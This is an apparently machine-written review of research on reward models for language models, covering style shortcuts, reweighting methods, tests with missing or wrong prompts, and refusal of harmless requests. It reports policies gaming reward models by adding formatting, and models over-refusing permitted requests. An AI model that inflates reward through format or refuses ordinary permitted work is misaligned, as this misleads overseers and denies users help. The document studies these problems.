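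For structure, the cue with the most striking figure, training did not amplify the preference beyond what was in the labels. People preferred the structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed in only about 15 per cent of pairs, the lowest rate for any cue. The training data also favoured structure. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the structured answer was the chosen one in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer had structure.

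The training labels favoured jargon more than new human raters did. Where only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4 per cent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the new raters preferred the version with jargon only 20.9 per cent of the time. The reward models preferred it 47.5 per cent of the time, which is closer to the training labels than to the new raters. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real expertise, and the rewriting removes that connection.

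The measure can also exaggerate a small weight. Suppose a reward model learned the training preference for jargon exactly, adding ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, to the score of any answer with jargon. If two answers differed only in jargon, the model would give the one with jargon a 54.4 per cent probability of being preferred. But that answer would score higher every time, so the measured preference would be 100 per cent. Counting which answer scores higher does not show how heavily the model weighs a cue against a real difference in quality.

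Length and vagueness provide better evidence of amplification. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that these cues had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the raters' choices. Yet the reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7 per cent. The labels do not easily explain this gap, although a correlation over ordinary training pairs also reflects everything else that differs between the answers.

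Even if training did amplify these cues, simplicity may not be the reason, because the reward models could have inherited the preference from pretraining. Length is a simple feature, but vagueness depends on meaning. Explaining the preference for vagueness by simplicity would require evidence that a pretrained network extracts vagueness more easily than the qualities people prefer, which the study did not measure. All four reward models were also trained on the same data collection.

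Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the reward models extra training on up to 1,000 new pairs per cue. In most of these pairs, the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the cue. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For structure, it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, because the extra training pushed the reward models' preference for structure below people's. All of these figures are averages over questions, so they can show that a cue has too much or too little weight, but not whether the reward models favour lists for the right questions.

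### A format preference from a few hundred pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how little data it takes to create a format preference. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. Then they added a few pairs whose responses differed only in format, always marking the formatted one as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs, with ties counted as half.

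| Biased pairs added | Bold text preferred | Lists preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have a large effect because the two responses in each pair differ only in format, and the reward model can lower the loss on them only by rewarding the format. The researchers had removed all other pairs with formatting, so no remaining pair provides evidence against rewarding it.

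The reward model overweights bold text because of the labels, so the experiment is not evidence of simplicity bias. It also cannot show that the model missed an interaction, because bold text was never the worse choice in the added pairs. A variation could test for a missed interaction by adding the same number of pairs, with bold text winning for some kinds of question and losing for others, and comparing how many pairs the model needs to learn each rule.

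A slight imbalance in the labels can also produce a strong preference in existing reward models. In one model's training data, emojis appeared in 0.49 per cent of preferred responses and 0.61 per cent of rejected ones. In test pairs that differed only in emojis, the model preferred the version with emojis 15 per cent of the time. As with jargon, even a small penalty decides the outcome if it is consistent and nothing else differs.

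Policies trained on the biased reward models learned to exploit the preference. Zhang and colleagues had a reward model rank five responses to each prompt, then trained the policy to prefer the best over the worst. The policy learned to use more bold text and lists, even with the baseline reward model. The effect was stronger when the policy kept producing new responses for the reward model to rank during training. After one round with 20,000 prompts, this procedure produced about as much formatting as a single pass over 60,000, and further rounds added more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy can raise its reward more easily by changing the format than by improving the content.

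Biased labels can also arise without anyone intending them. One cheap way to make preference pairs is to take one response from a large language model and one from a smaller model, and to treat the large model's response as the better one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that any stylistic habit that differs between the two models then predicts the label. If the large model uses a format in a fraction p_c of its responses and the small one in a fraction p_r, the format alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

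1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

On a set of school maths problems, a classifier given only the formatting of responses, not their length, separated chosen from rejected ones with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

This kind of shortcut can itself be an interaction. Suppose the large model uses headings in 80 per cent of its maths answers and 20 per cent of its coding answers, and the small model does the reverse. If half the prompts are maths and half are coding, headings have no main effect, but within each subject their presence or absence identifies the chosen response 80 per cent of the time. Only a reward model that can learn interactions could exploit this shortcut. Curci and colleagues show mathematically that such cancellation is possible, but their style test covers only maths, so it does not show how common cancellation is.

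### Giving some training pairs less weight

If labels cause a reward model to give a cue too much weight, changing how much each pair counts should reduce that excess weight. *DynaCF* recomputes the pairs' weights throughout training. It uses fixed rules to edit each chosen response, neutralising its formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases while keeping its content. The pair's sensitivity, s, is based on how much the edit changes the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, with a penalty added if the edit reverses the ranking. The pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is 1 − s, with a minimum of 0.1.

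*Patterning in Practice* instead calculates the weights from a trained reward model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the loss on the easy, normal and hard splits of RM-Bench. They solved for weights that would raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, then trained a new reward model with those weights. About 5 per cent of the training pairs had negative weights, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy with ordinary training and with reweighting.

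| Reward model and domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, 4B parameters | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 |
| DynaCF, 8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Patterning, 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Patterning, chat only | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Patterning, code only | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Patterning, harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

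A smaller weight on style should raise accuracy on hard pairs, lower it on easy ones and leave normal pairs alone. Patterning's overall results fit this description closely, so they show that style had too much weight. DynaCF's results do not fit it, since accuracy held steady on easy pairs and rose on normal ones. The DynaCF reward models must also have become better at recognising the right answer. This agrees with the idea that an easy cue had kept them from learning harder evidence in the same preference pairs. However, the editing rules specified which properties of a response are superficial, and ordinary training lacks that information. The gains also came on pairs that an additive score could rank correctly, so they are not evidence about missed interactions between style and context.

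Accuracy depended heavily on when the weights were computed. When DynaCF computed the sensitivity scores once, before training the 4B model, accuracy on hard pairs was 38.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for ordinary training, and accuracy on easy and normal pairs also fell. Computing the scores once after a short warm-up gave 40.2 per cent on hard pairs, and updating them more often raised this step by step to 50.0. DynaCF's explanation is that an untrained reward model has not yet formed the preferences that make a pair a shortcut. The early scores may therefore have been little better than noise, in which case the method would have suppressed useful pairs more or less at random. Either way, a pair's surface features alone do not determine how much it encourages a shortcut.

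Patterning's average result hides differences between domains. On code, the reward model could barely distinguish correct from incorrect answers when the styles matched (52.2 per cent accuracy), so style determined most of its choices when the styles differed. Reweighting changed almost nothing here. Even removing the influence of style completely would have raised accuracy on hard code pairs only to about 50 per cent, because the reward model had not learned to recognise correct code.

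On chat, the easy and hard splits ended up nearly equal, so style no longer helped or hurt on average. But both remained about 9 points below the normal split, and all three would be the same if style had stopped mattering altogether. Perhaps the reward model still favoured elaborate answers to some questions and plain answers to others, largely regardless of correctness. The rewriting may also have changed the content of some answers.

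The results on harmless requests are the clearest sign of an interaction. A good response to these requests gives a full answer and a bad one refuses, so length is often a sign of quality. Reweighting the training pairs to reduce reliance on style lowered scores by 44 points on easy pairs and 17 on normal ones. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the drops shrank to 13 and 4.5 points, and the overall gain on hard pairs remained. These pairs had taught the reward model to prefer answers over refusals for harmless requests, as well as to favour length.

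A second set of weights, with separate targets for each domain, avoided most of this conflict. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 12.1 points in chat and 9.8 on the harmless requests, while easy pairs lost only about 2 points in each. So the same network, trained on the same preference pairs with different weights and some labels reversed, could learn to rely less on style in one context without losing a useful preference in another. But the weights came from RM-Bench itself, so the researchers had supplied information about when style is misleading. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, which suggests that part of the gain was specific to RM-Bench.

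## Reward models tested without the question

The most direct test for interactions between prompt and response is to keep the responses fixed and remove or replace the question. A reward model without such interactions would rank the responses the same way with the right question, a wrong one or none. A change in ranking is therefore evidence of an interaction, but a change in one response's score may not be, because a new prompt can shift every score by the same amount.

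### Maths solutions without their questions

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. These models learn from solutions labelled right or wrong, not from preference pairs. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. The researchers then repeated the test with the question deleted, with the question swapped for another problem's, or with half of each solution cut off.

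The table shows the percentage of problems on which each reward model chose a correct solution from eight candidates, averaged over four benchmarks. A strong maths model wrote the solutions for the two Skywork reward models, and a small general model wrote them for the two Llama ones.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Wrong question | Second half of solution deleted |
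|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| Llama, 8B, trained on outcomes | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama, 8B, trained on steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

Without the question, the reward models kept between 61 and 89 per cent of the improvement from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. The Skywork results are weak evidence for this, because selection added only about two points even with the question included. The Llama results are more informative. Deleting the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained from selection in one case and 1.9 of 8.2 in the other.

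A small drop in accuracy when the question is removed does not prove that a reward model ignores the question, because the model could infer much of it from the solution. A solution usually repeats the quantities in the question and states what it is calculating, so a reader can often find a mistake in it without seeing the question.

The wrong question hurt the Llama models far more, and they then chose no better than if there had been no selection. An additive scorer would have chosen the same solutions as before, but a mismatched question changes which solution these reward models prefer, so they do take the question into account. Both Skywork models, however, did slightly worse with half the solution missing than with the wrong question.

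Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in each question with random ones. This changed the smallest reward model's scores more than deleting or swapping the question did, especially on school word problems. They take this as further evidence that reward models check for consistency instead of understanding the problem. But new numbers usually make a correct solution wrong, so an ideal judge would change its score too. The reward model may only have checked whether the numbers in the solution also appear in the question. Even that check would be an interaction between prompt and response, though a very simple one.

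### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *RRM* that ordinary preference pairs cannot always teach a reward model to use the prompt. In their causal graph, the prompt and the two responses together determine a contextual signal S, which is how much better one response meets the request. The responses alone determine an artefact A, such as a difference in length or formatting. The preference label depends on S and may also depend on A.

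Suppose the log-odds of the label are b_S·S + b_A·A, and A equals S in every training pair. Only the sum b_S + b_A then affects the loss, so a model that relies entirely on the artefact A fits the data as well as one that ignores it, and no learner could distinguish the two from this data. Simplicity bias would only influence which of the equally good solutions the network reaches.

Their remedy is to add pairs that include responses to other prompts. For each prompt, they take the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples, which gives four borrowed responses and 14 new pairs. Eight of these contain one of the prompt's own responses and a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response is always labeled as better, even if it was the rejected response in the original pair. The other six contain two borrowed responses and are labeled as ties.

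These pairs penalise a scorer that prefers longer answers regardless of the prompt, because a long borrowed answer should lose to a short relevant one and tie with a short irrelevant one. But they add no information about how to rank two relevant answers. A scorer could give zero to every irrelevant response and a positive score that grows with length to every relevant one. It would fit all 14 pairs and still always prefer the longer of two relevant answers. The proof in *RRM* that the added pairs remove the artefact's influence does not rule out such a scorer. If the method works, it may be partly because networks tend not to learn a rule as complicated as "length counts only when the answer is relevant".

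Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested the method with a model that reads both responses together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. The added pairs raised its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent on the difficult chat questions and from 78.5 to 83.9 per cent on safety, but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent on reasoning.

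They also trained policies on the two models' preferences. The policy from the new model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5 for the other. Without the adjustment for length, the rates were 43.3 and 41.1. Most of the advantage therefore came from giving similarly appealing answers in fewer words, as the average length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties made almost no difference.

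The gains may come from balancing a cue such as length rather than from teaching the model to relate answers to questions. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60 per cent of the original pairs, and the added pairs made the lengths much more even. Singhal and colleagues' mismatched pairs may have worked in the same way. In a further experiment, Liu, Xiong and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the chosen responses. The ordinary model learned to favour responses with the phrase, and the model trained with borrowed responses did so less. The added pairs again balanced the cue, because they included rejected responses with the phrase, which the original data lacked.

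The ordinary model was already good at recognising irrelevant answers. Before the final training, the researchers took a random half of the added pairs and discarded those on which the ordinary model's probability was within 0.2 of the target. Their reported totals, 700,000 original pairs and 2.4 million after the addition, imply that they discarded about 65 per cent.

### How far a score falls under the wrong prompt

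Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this ability directly in finished reward models. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four other prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. Their mismatch margin is the average drop in score under the wrong prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the scores under the right ones.

This margin isolates the interaction term h in r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y). The response is the same in both cases, so g(y) cancels. The prompt's own contribution f(x) also cancels on average, because the wrong prompts come from the same dataset as the right ones. What remains is

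margin = (E[h(x, y)] − E[h(x′, y)]) / SD,

where x is the response's own prompt and x′ a random one. An additive scorer would have a margin of about zero, and the right prompt would produce the highest of the five scores 20 per cent of the time.

Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had margins between 1.09 and 3.65, and 88 to 99 per cent of responses scored highest with the right prompt. Rewording a prompt moved the scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. These reward models therefore capture whether a response fits the prompt.

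Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with an uninformative instruction such as "Please respond." On one dataset with the original prompts, a response that people rated one standard deviation higher than another response to the same prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher on average. With the uninformative instruction, this difference fell to between −0.19 and 0.21, and it was negative for three of the six reward models. Removing the question therefore did much more harm here than in Xu and colleagues' experiment, probably because an ordinary answer repeats less of its question than a maths solution does.

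Preference datasets do not normally include mismatched prompts, so the reward models must have learned to penalise them elsewhere, most plausibly in pretraining, where a language model has to learn which answers follow which questions in order to predict text. Even a network with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on a few thousand ordinary preference pairs, gave the right prompt the highest score for 91 per cent of responses.

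The training objective also affects the margin. At 1.7 billion parameters, networks trained with the Bradley-Terry loss had an average margin of 2.00, compared with 2.75 for networks trained to predict each response's rating, although the two were about equally accurate on pairs. Part of this difference arises because the margin is measured in standard deviations of the score. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain f(x), so scores vary more between prompts, which increases the standard deviation and lowers the margin. When the standard deviation includes only variation among responses to the same prompt, the rating-trained networks' lead shrinks from 38 per cent to roughly 14.

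The margin also depends on the format of the input. Deleting the marker that ends the response reduced the margins of four reward models by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations, perhaps because the network computes its score at that point. Tests that delete the question may have a similar problem, since they give the reward model a kind of input that was not in its training data.

### From the wrong topic to the wrong detail

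A random prompt usually concerns a different subject, so a reward model can detect the mismatch by comparing topics. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore tried prompts closer to the original. They used a related prompt that asked for something else, a narrower version of the original (a sub-question) and a broader version (a superset question). The table gives the margins, along with accuracy on two parts of RewardBench 2, where the reward model must pick the one good response out of four and guessing gives 25 per cent. "Focus" tests whether it picks the answer that stays on topic, and "precise instructions" tests whether it picks the one that meets an exact constraint.

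| Reward model | Random prompt | Related task | Sub-question | Superset question | Focus | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 96% | 49% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 3.60 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 94% | 41% |
| Tulu-3 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 51% | 36% |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 73% | 42% |
| URM | 3.25 | 2.16 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 97% | 46% |
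| DPA | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 75% | 30% |

The margins shrink as the wrong prompt gets closer to the right one. This isn't necessarily a fault, because an answer to the full question may also serve someone who asked only part of it. Nobody collected human ratings of the mismatched pairs, so it is unclear how far the scores should have fallen. For two of the models, Skywork-Llama-3.1 and DPA, part of the related-task margin comes from the prompts alone. The original prompt scored higher more often than chance even when both prompts were paired with the same stock reply.

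The accuracy figures are measured against known right answers. Every reward model was better at judging whether a response stayed on topic than at checking exact instructions, with best scores of 97 and 49 per cent respectively. Exact instructions involve an interaction between prompt and response that these models might miss, because a feature that satisfies one prompt can violate another. But some constraints are hard to check in themselves, such as those that require counting words, so a low score does not show that the reward model overlooked the instruction.

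### Preferences that a context reverses

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which the correct preference always depends on an added context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza industry. The first is better if the context asks for nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if it asks about the economic impact. Every pair appears with two contexts that reverse the preference, so the criterion is a balanced XOR type, and an additive scorer would be right half the time.

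The context is either a criterion, which names the desired feature, or a scenario, which describes the user's situation and leaves the reader to infer that feature. In a separate test, the researchers said they were looking for bad examples and told the models to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with most of the original human preferences. The table shows percentage agreement with the labels. Its last two columns use the original human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

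| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Arena, no context | Arena, bad examples wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 71.9 |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 77.6 | 64.8 |
| Same model, trained on reversals | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 77.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 72.0 | 39.3 |

The two ordinary reward models, UltraRM and the untuned Mistral model, had learned much of this interaction without special training. They did worse when they had to infer the criterion from a scenario, and they mostly still preferred good answers when the context called for bad ones. The main effect of quality is very strong there, and ordinary preference data would hardly ever contradict it.

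Training on about 34,000 examples, many of them with reversed preferences, brought the Mistral model close to the human agreement rates of 97 per cent on criteria and 95 per cent on scenarios. Its accuracy also rose from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent on other researchers' test, in which the better response depends on the system prompt. The network could evidently learn such interactions once the data required them. This suggests that the earlier errors came from the data, but it does not rule out simplicity bias, because balanced data cont
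ains no simple cue for a biased network to rely on.

The dataset is also easier than many real requests. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write it so that the right choice was clear, and the context often shares a topic with the better response, as "economic impact" does with an essay on sales. A reward model that only matches topics could therefore solve many of the cases. High accuracy on this dataset doesn't show that the model would also respond to a condition that changes the right answer but not the topic, such as a word limit or the reader's level of knowledge.

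*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that excludes this shortcut. The reward model receives a new pair of responses along with examples of a particular user's past preferences. The researchers reverse the preferences in those examples without changing the text of any prompt or response. They keep only reversals that should also reverse the preference in the new pair, and count how often a model that was right at first changes its prediction. Matching topics cannot help, because the reversal leaves the topics unchanged.

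## Refusals, whose value depends on the request

Refusal is the clearest XOR-type criterion that a reward model has to learn, because refusing is good when the request is harmful and bad when it is harmless. Rewarding refusals of harmless requests produces a policy that turns away ordinary users, while rewarding compliance with harmful requests produces one that helps people do harm.

### When most of the requests are harmful

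Suppose a preference dataset contains 1,000 pairs, each with one refusal and one compliant answer. The refusal wins in the 800 pairs where the request is harmful, and the answer wins in the 200 where it is harmless. A scorer limited to main effects can only add a fixed bonus b to every refusal, so it gives the refusal the same probability of winning, σ(b), in all 1,000 pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when this probability equals the refusal's share of wins, 0.8, which makes b = ln 4 (about 1.39). The table shows the best bonus for three mixes of requests, with ties counted as half.

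| Share of harmful requests | Bonus for refusing | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, harmful | Accuracy, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +1.39 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

When the mix of requests is reversed, the scorer learns the opposite cue. The first and last scorers therefore disagree about every pair, even though each has the same overall accuracy on its own data.

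Optimising a policy can greatly magnify the effect of the bonus. The best policy multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(b/β), where b is the bonus and β is the weight of the Kullback-Leibler penalty. If a language model refuses 1 per cent of harmless requests before this training, β = 0.5 raises the odds 16-fold, so that it refuses about 14 per cent. With β = 0.1 the odds rise about a million-fold, and it refuses practically all of them.

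The 200 harmless pairs contain the evidence for the full rule. The scorer's average loss on them is 1.61, more than twice the loss from guessing, so they keep pushing the network towards an exception. By the formula 2p(1 − p), learning the cue reduces the average push towards the interaction from 0.5 to 0.32, so the network should learn the exception more slowly but still learn it. If a reward model still preferred refusals for harmless requests after long training on such data, that would be good evidence of simplicity bias. The same failure would be weak evidence if refusals almost never lost in the training data.

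### Scores on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on both harmful and harmless requests. In 490 of its 740 safety pairs, the better response is a refusal. The other 250 pairs use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. These questions come from XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, which also supplies 154 of the harmful prompts. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would be right on 66 per cent of the safety pairs.

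The table shows two examples of each pattern that Lambert and colleagues describe: reward models that handle both kinds of request, those that lean towards refusing, and those that lean towards complying. The last column is the average over all 740 pairs.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | All safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 93.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
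| Starling-RM, 34B | 84.0 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 88.2 |
| StableLM 2 Chat, 12B | 93.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 14B | 93.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 76.3 |
| UltraRM, 13B | 18.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 |
| Zephyr Gemma, 7B | 25.0 | 51.3 | 92.4 | 52.9 |

The average does not show the difference between the patterns. StableLM averaged 82.6 per cent but did little better than guessing on harmless questions with alarming words. UltraRM and Zephyr Gemma scored below the 66 per cent that a scorer would get by always preferring the refusal.

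However, none of the six behaves like a scorer with only a fixed bonus. Such a scorer's accuracies on the two XSTest columns would add up to 100, because whatever it gained on one it would lose on the other. The actual sums run from 122 for Qwen1.5 to 191 for Starling-RM. Even UltraRM, which leans heavily towards compliance, has a sum of 161, so it distinguishes many harmful requests from harmless ones, and its main fault is a badly placed threshold.

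These are early results, and several later judges and reward models do better. *CARMO* (2024) reports scores for four general language models used as judges. They were right on 84 to 97 per cent of the XSTest pairs that call for a refusal and 95 to 98 per cent of those that call for an answer, but on only 74 to 81 per cent of the dangerous requests. The trained reward model in the reweighting experiments on RM-Bench also did well on harmless requests that sound harmful, even before reweighting. It did worse when the refusal had the more elaborate style, so some of its remaining errors came from style, which is unrelated to safety.

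Finished language models still differ in their general readiness to refuse. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline questions, with a rank correlation of 0.84. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same trade-off within a single model when developers strengthen its safety training. A main effect of refusal would produce this pattern. But the rates of wrong refusal in *SSP-Bench* were fairly low, averaging 16.3 per cent for questions about hate and discrimination, the worst topic, and 3.3 per cent for questions about illegal activities. The models therefore take the request into account, but seem to do so less well on some subjects than on others.

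### When the answer reveals the request

High accuracy on both halves of XSTest does not prove that a reward model combines the request with the response. Suppose it gives 2 points to a harmless answer, 1 to a refusal and 0 to an answer with harmful content, and ignores the prompt. Under a harmful request, the refusal beats the harmful answer. Under a harmless request, the harmless answer beats the refusal. The scorer gets every pair right, and its rule is even additive:

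r = 1 + (complies) − 2 · (contains harmful content).

Judging refusals is an XOR problem if the features are "refuses" and "harmless request", but a sum is enough if one of the features is the harmfulness of the answer. A compliant answer usually shows what the request was, much as a maths solution repeats its problem. This also limits RM-Bench, because Liu and colleagues had an uncensored language model write the bad responses to prompts that call for a refusal, and those responses contain information that is harmful whatever the prompt. Deleting the prompt, as in the experiments on maths solutions, would show how much of a reward model's accuracy depends on it.

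A reward model needs to capture the interaction between features when the same answer is acceptable in one situation and not in another. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, built a dataset of 45 such cases, each with one neutral request and two possible motives. For example, someone who asks for classic jokes may be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The 480 participants gave 3,840 ratings. For each rating, they received a request and a motive, then read one of five kinds of response, from flat refusal to full compliance.

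People preferred full compliance whether their assigned motive was harmless or malicious, and the motive made almost no difference to their ratings. If developers used ratings like these as preference labels, the labels would contain a main effect of compliance and hardly any interaction between compliance and motive, so a reward model that always favoured compliance would have learned them correctly. The finding applies mainly to feedback from users, because annotators who follow a written safety policy judge from a different position. Even if motive had affected the ratings, a reward model could not have learned that effect, because the request did not state the motive.

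Zheng and colleagues also found that partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on, halved the negative reactions that flat refusals caused. The six reward models they tested undervalued it. A reward model that scores such responses too low pushes the policy to either refuse or comply fully, even when a partial answer is possible.

### Does the failure follow the training data?

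According to Lambert and colleagues, two versions of the chat model Zephyr differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset. One version scored 74.3 per cent on safety and the other 61.0, a gap that Lambert and colleagues attribute to the removal of refusals from the data. Since two thirds of the safety pairs favour refusal, a general shift towards compliance would be enough to lower the score. Verhoeven and colleagues report that, for one dataset, reward models generalise to compliance but have to memorise refusals. This may have a similar cause if refusals are seldom the preferred response in that dataset.

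The most detailed evidence comes from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI. They trained a reward model on helpfulness data plus human safety judgements, which made up 1 per cent of the total. The policy they trained against it refused every harmless request in their evaluation. The safety data had about as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, so counting prompts would not have revealed a problem. But annotators had included a refusal among the bad responses for only a third of the harmless prompts, so the data contained three times as many high-ranked refusals as low-ranked ones.

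That ratio is close to the 80 per cent in the worked example, but the reward model had not simply learned a fixed bonus for refusals. A fixed bonus would have put refusals clearly ahead of helpful answers on harmless requests, but their average scores were almost the same. The helpfulness data may have lowered the scores for refusals, or the network may have partly learned that their value depends on the request. The near tie was still enough for the policy to learn to refuse everything. It may have settled on a stock refusal because one is easy to write and scores reliably.

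Mu and colleagues corrected the data by replacing one of the weaker responses to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The policy trained on the corrected reward model no longer refused everything, so most of the failure came from the data. In a human evaluation, the policy still refused 15 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 2 per cent for a policy trained on helpfulness alone.

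Simplicity bias could account for this remainder, but so could other aspects of the experiment. About 500 further prompts called for a gentle refusal, so the data slightly favoured refusing. The added refusals also came from a short list, and a reward model could learn to penalise their wording without learning that refusing a harmless request is wrong. The training steps themselves could also contribute. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) derives a condition under which a step that trains the helpful answer also strengthens refusal, because the two gradients overlap. However, that analysis covers the fine-tuning of language models, not reward models.

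The wording of refusals matters even when the mix of requests stays fixed. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned language models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, without a reward model. They split each response to a harmful request into a stock refusal and an explanation of what is wrong with the request, then trained on different combinations of the two. The table gives the share of requests with which Llama-3.1-8B complied.

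| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Neutral opening and explanation | 2% | 4% | 44% |

Removing the stock statement nearly doubled compliance with harmless requests and slightly reduced safety on one of the two tests. In the last row, responses began with a fixed phrase thanking the user for asking. This phrase contains no refusal, yet it lowered compliance with harmless requests almost as much as the stock statement did. A fixed opening is a single output that the network can easily learn to associate with whatever words harmful requests have in common. In a related comparison, explanations that named the requested action led to 80 per cent compliance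 on XSTest, compared with 66 per cent for those that referred only to "such a request".

Kim and Kim tested this explanation with five words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. Each word had its own training set, in which the stock refusal appeared only in responses to the roughly 51 harmful requests containing that word. Compliance with harmless requests containing the word then fell by 6 to 24 percentage points. The drop for "kill" was three of 50 test questions, and most of the drop for "money" also occurred when they chose a different word. The drops for "drug", "steal" and "shoot" were more specific to the chosen word.

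This is causal evidence that a word can become a shortcut to refusal. It is weaker evidence that the network neglected a better rule, because all 256 safety examples were harmful requests, with no harmless use of the word as a counterexample.

### Rewards that change with the request

Developers can also supply the interaction themselves, by deciding what kind of request a prompt is and then applying a different reward to each kind. Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards do this in detail. A written policy assigns each prompt to one of three types: requests that call for a brief, firm refusal, requests that call for a sympathetic one (for example, from someone in distress), and requests that the model should fulfil. A language model acting as grader then estimates the probability that simple statements about the response are true, such as that it refuses, that it is judgemental or that it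 is helpful. The total reward is

R(x, y) = R_RM(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y),

where R_RM is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φᵢ are the features and the wᵢ are weights. The formula is a weighted sum, but it contains interactions in two places. The rules depend on the type of request, so refusing counts in favour of a response under one type and against it under another. Some features are also products. The probability that a response is "ideal", for instance, comes from multiplying the probabilities of the statements that an ideal response has to satisfy, which is a soft version of AND.

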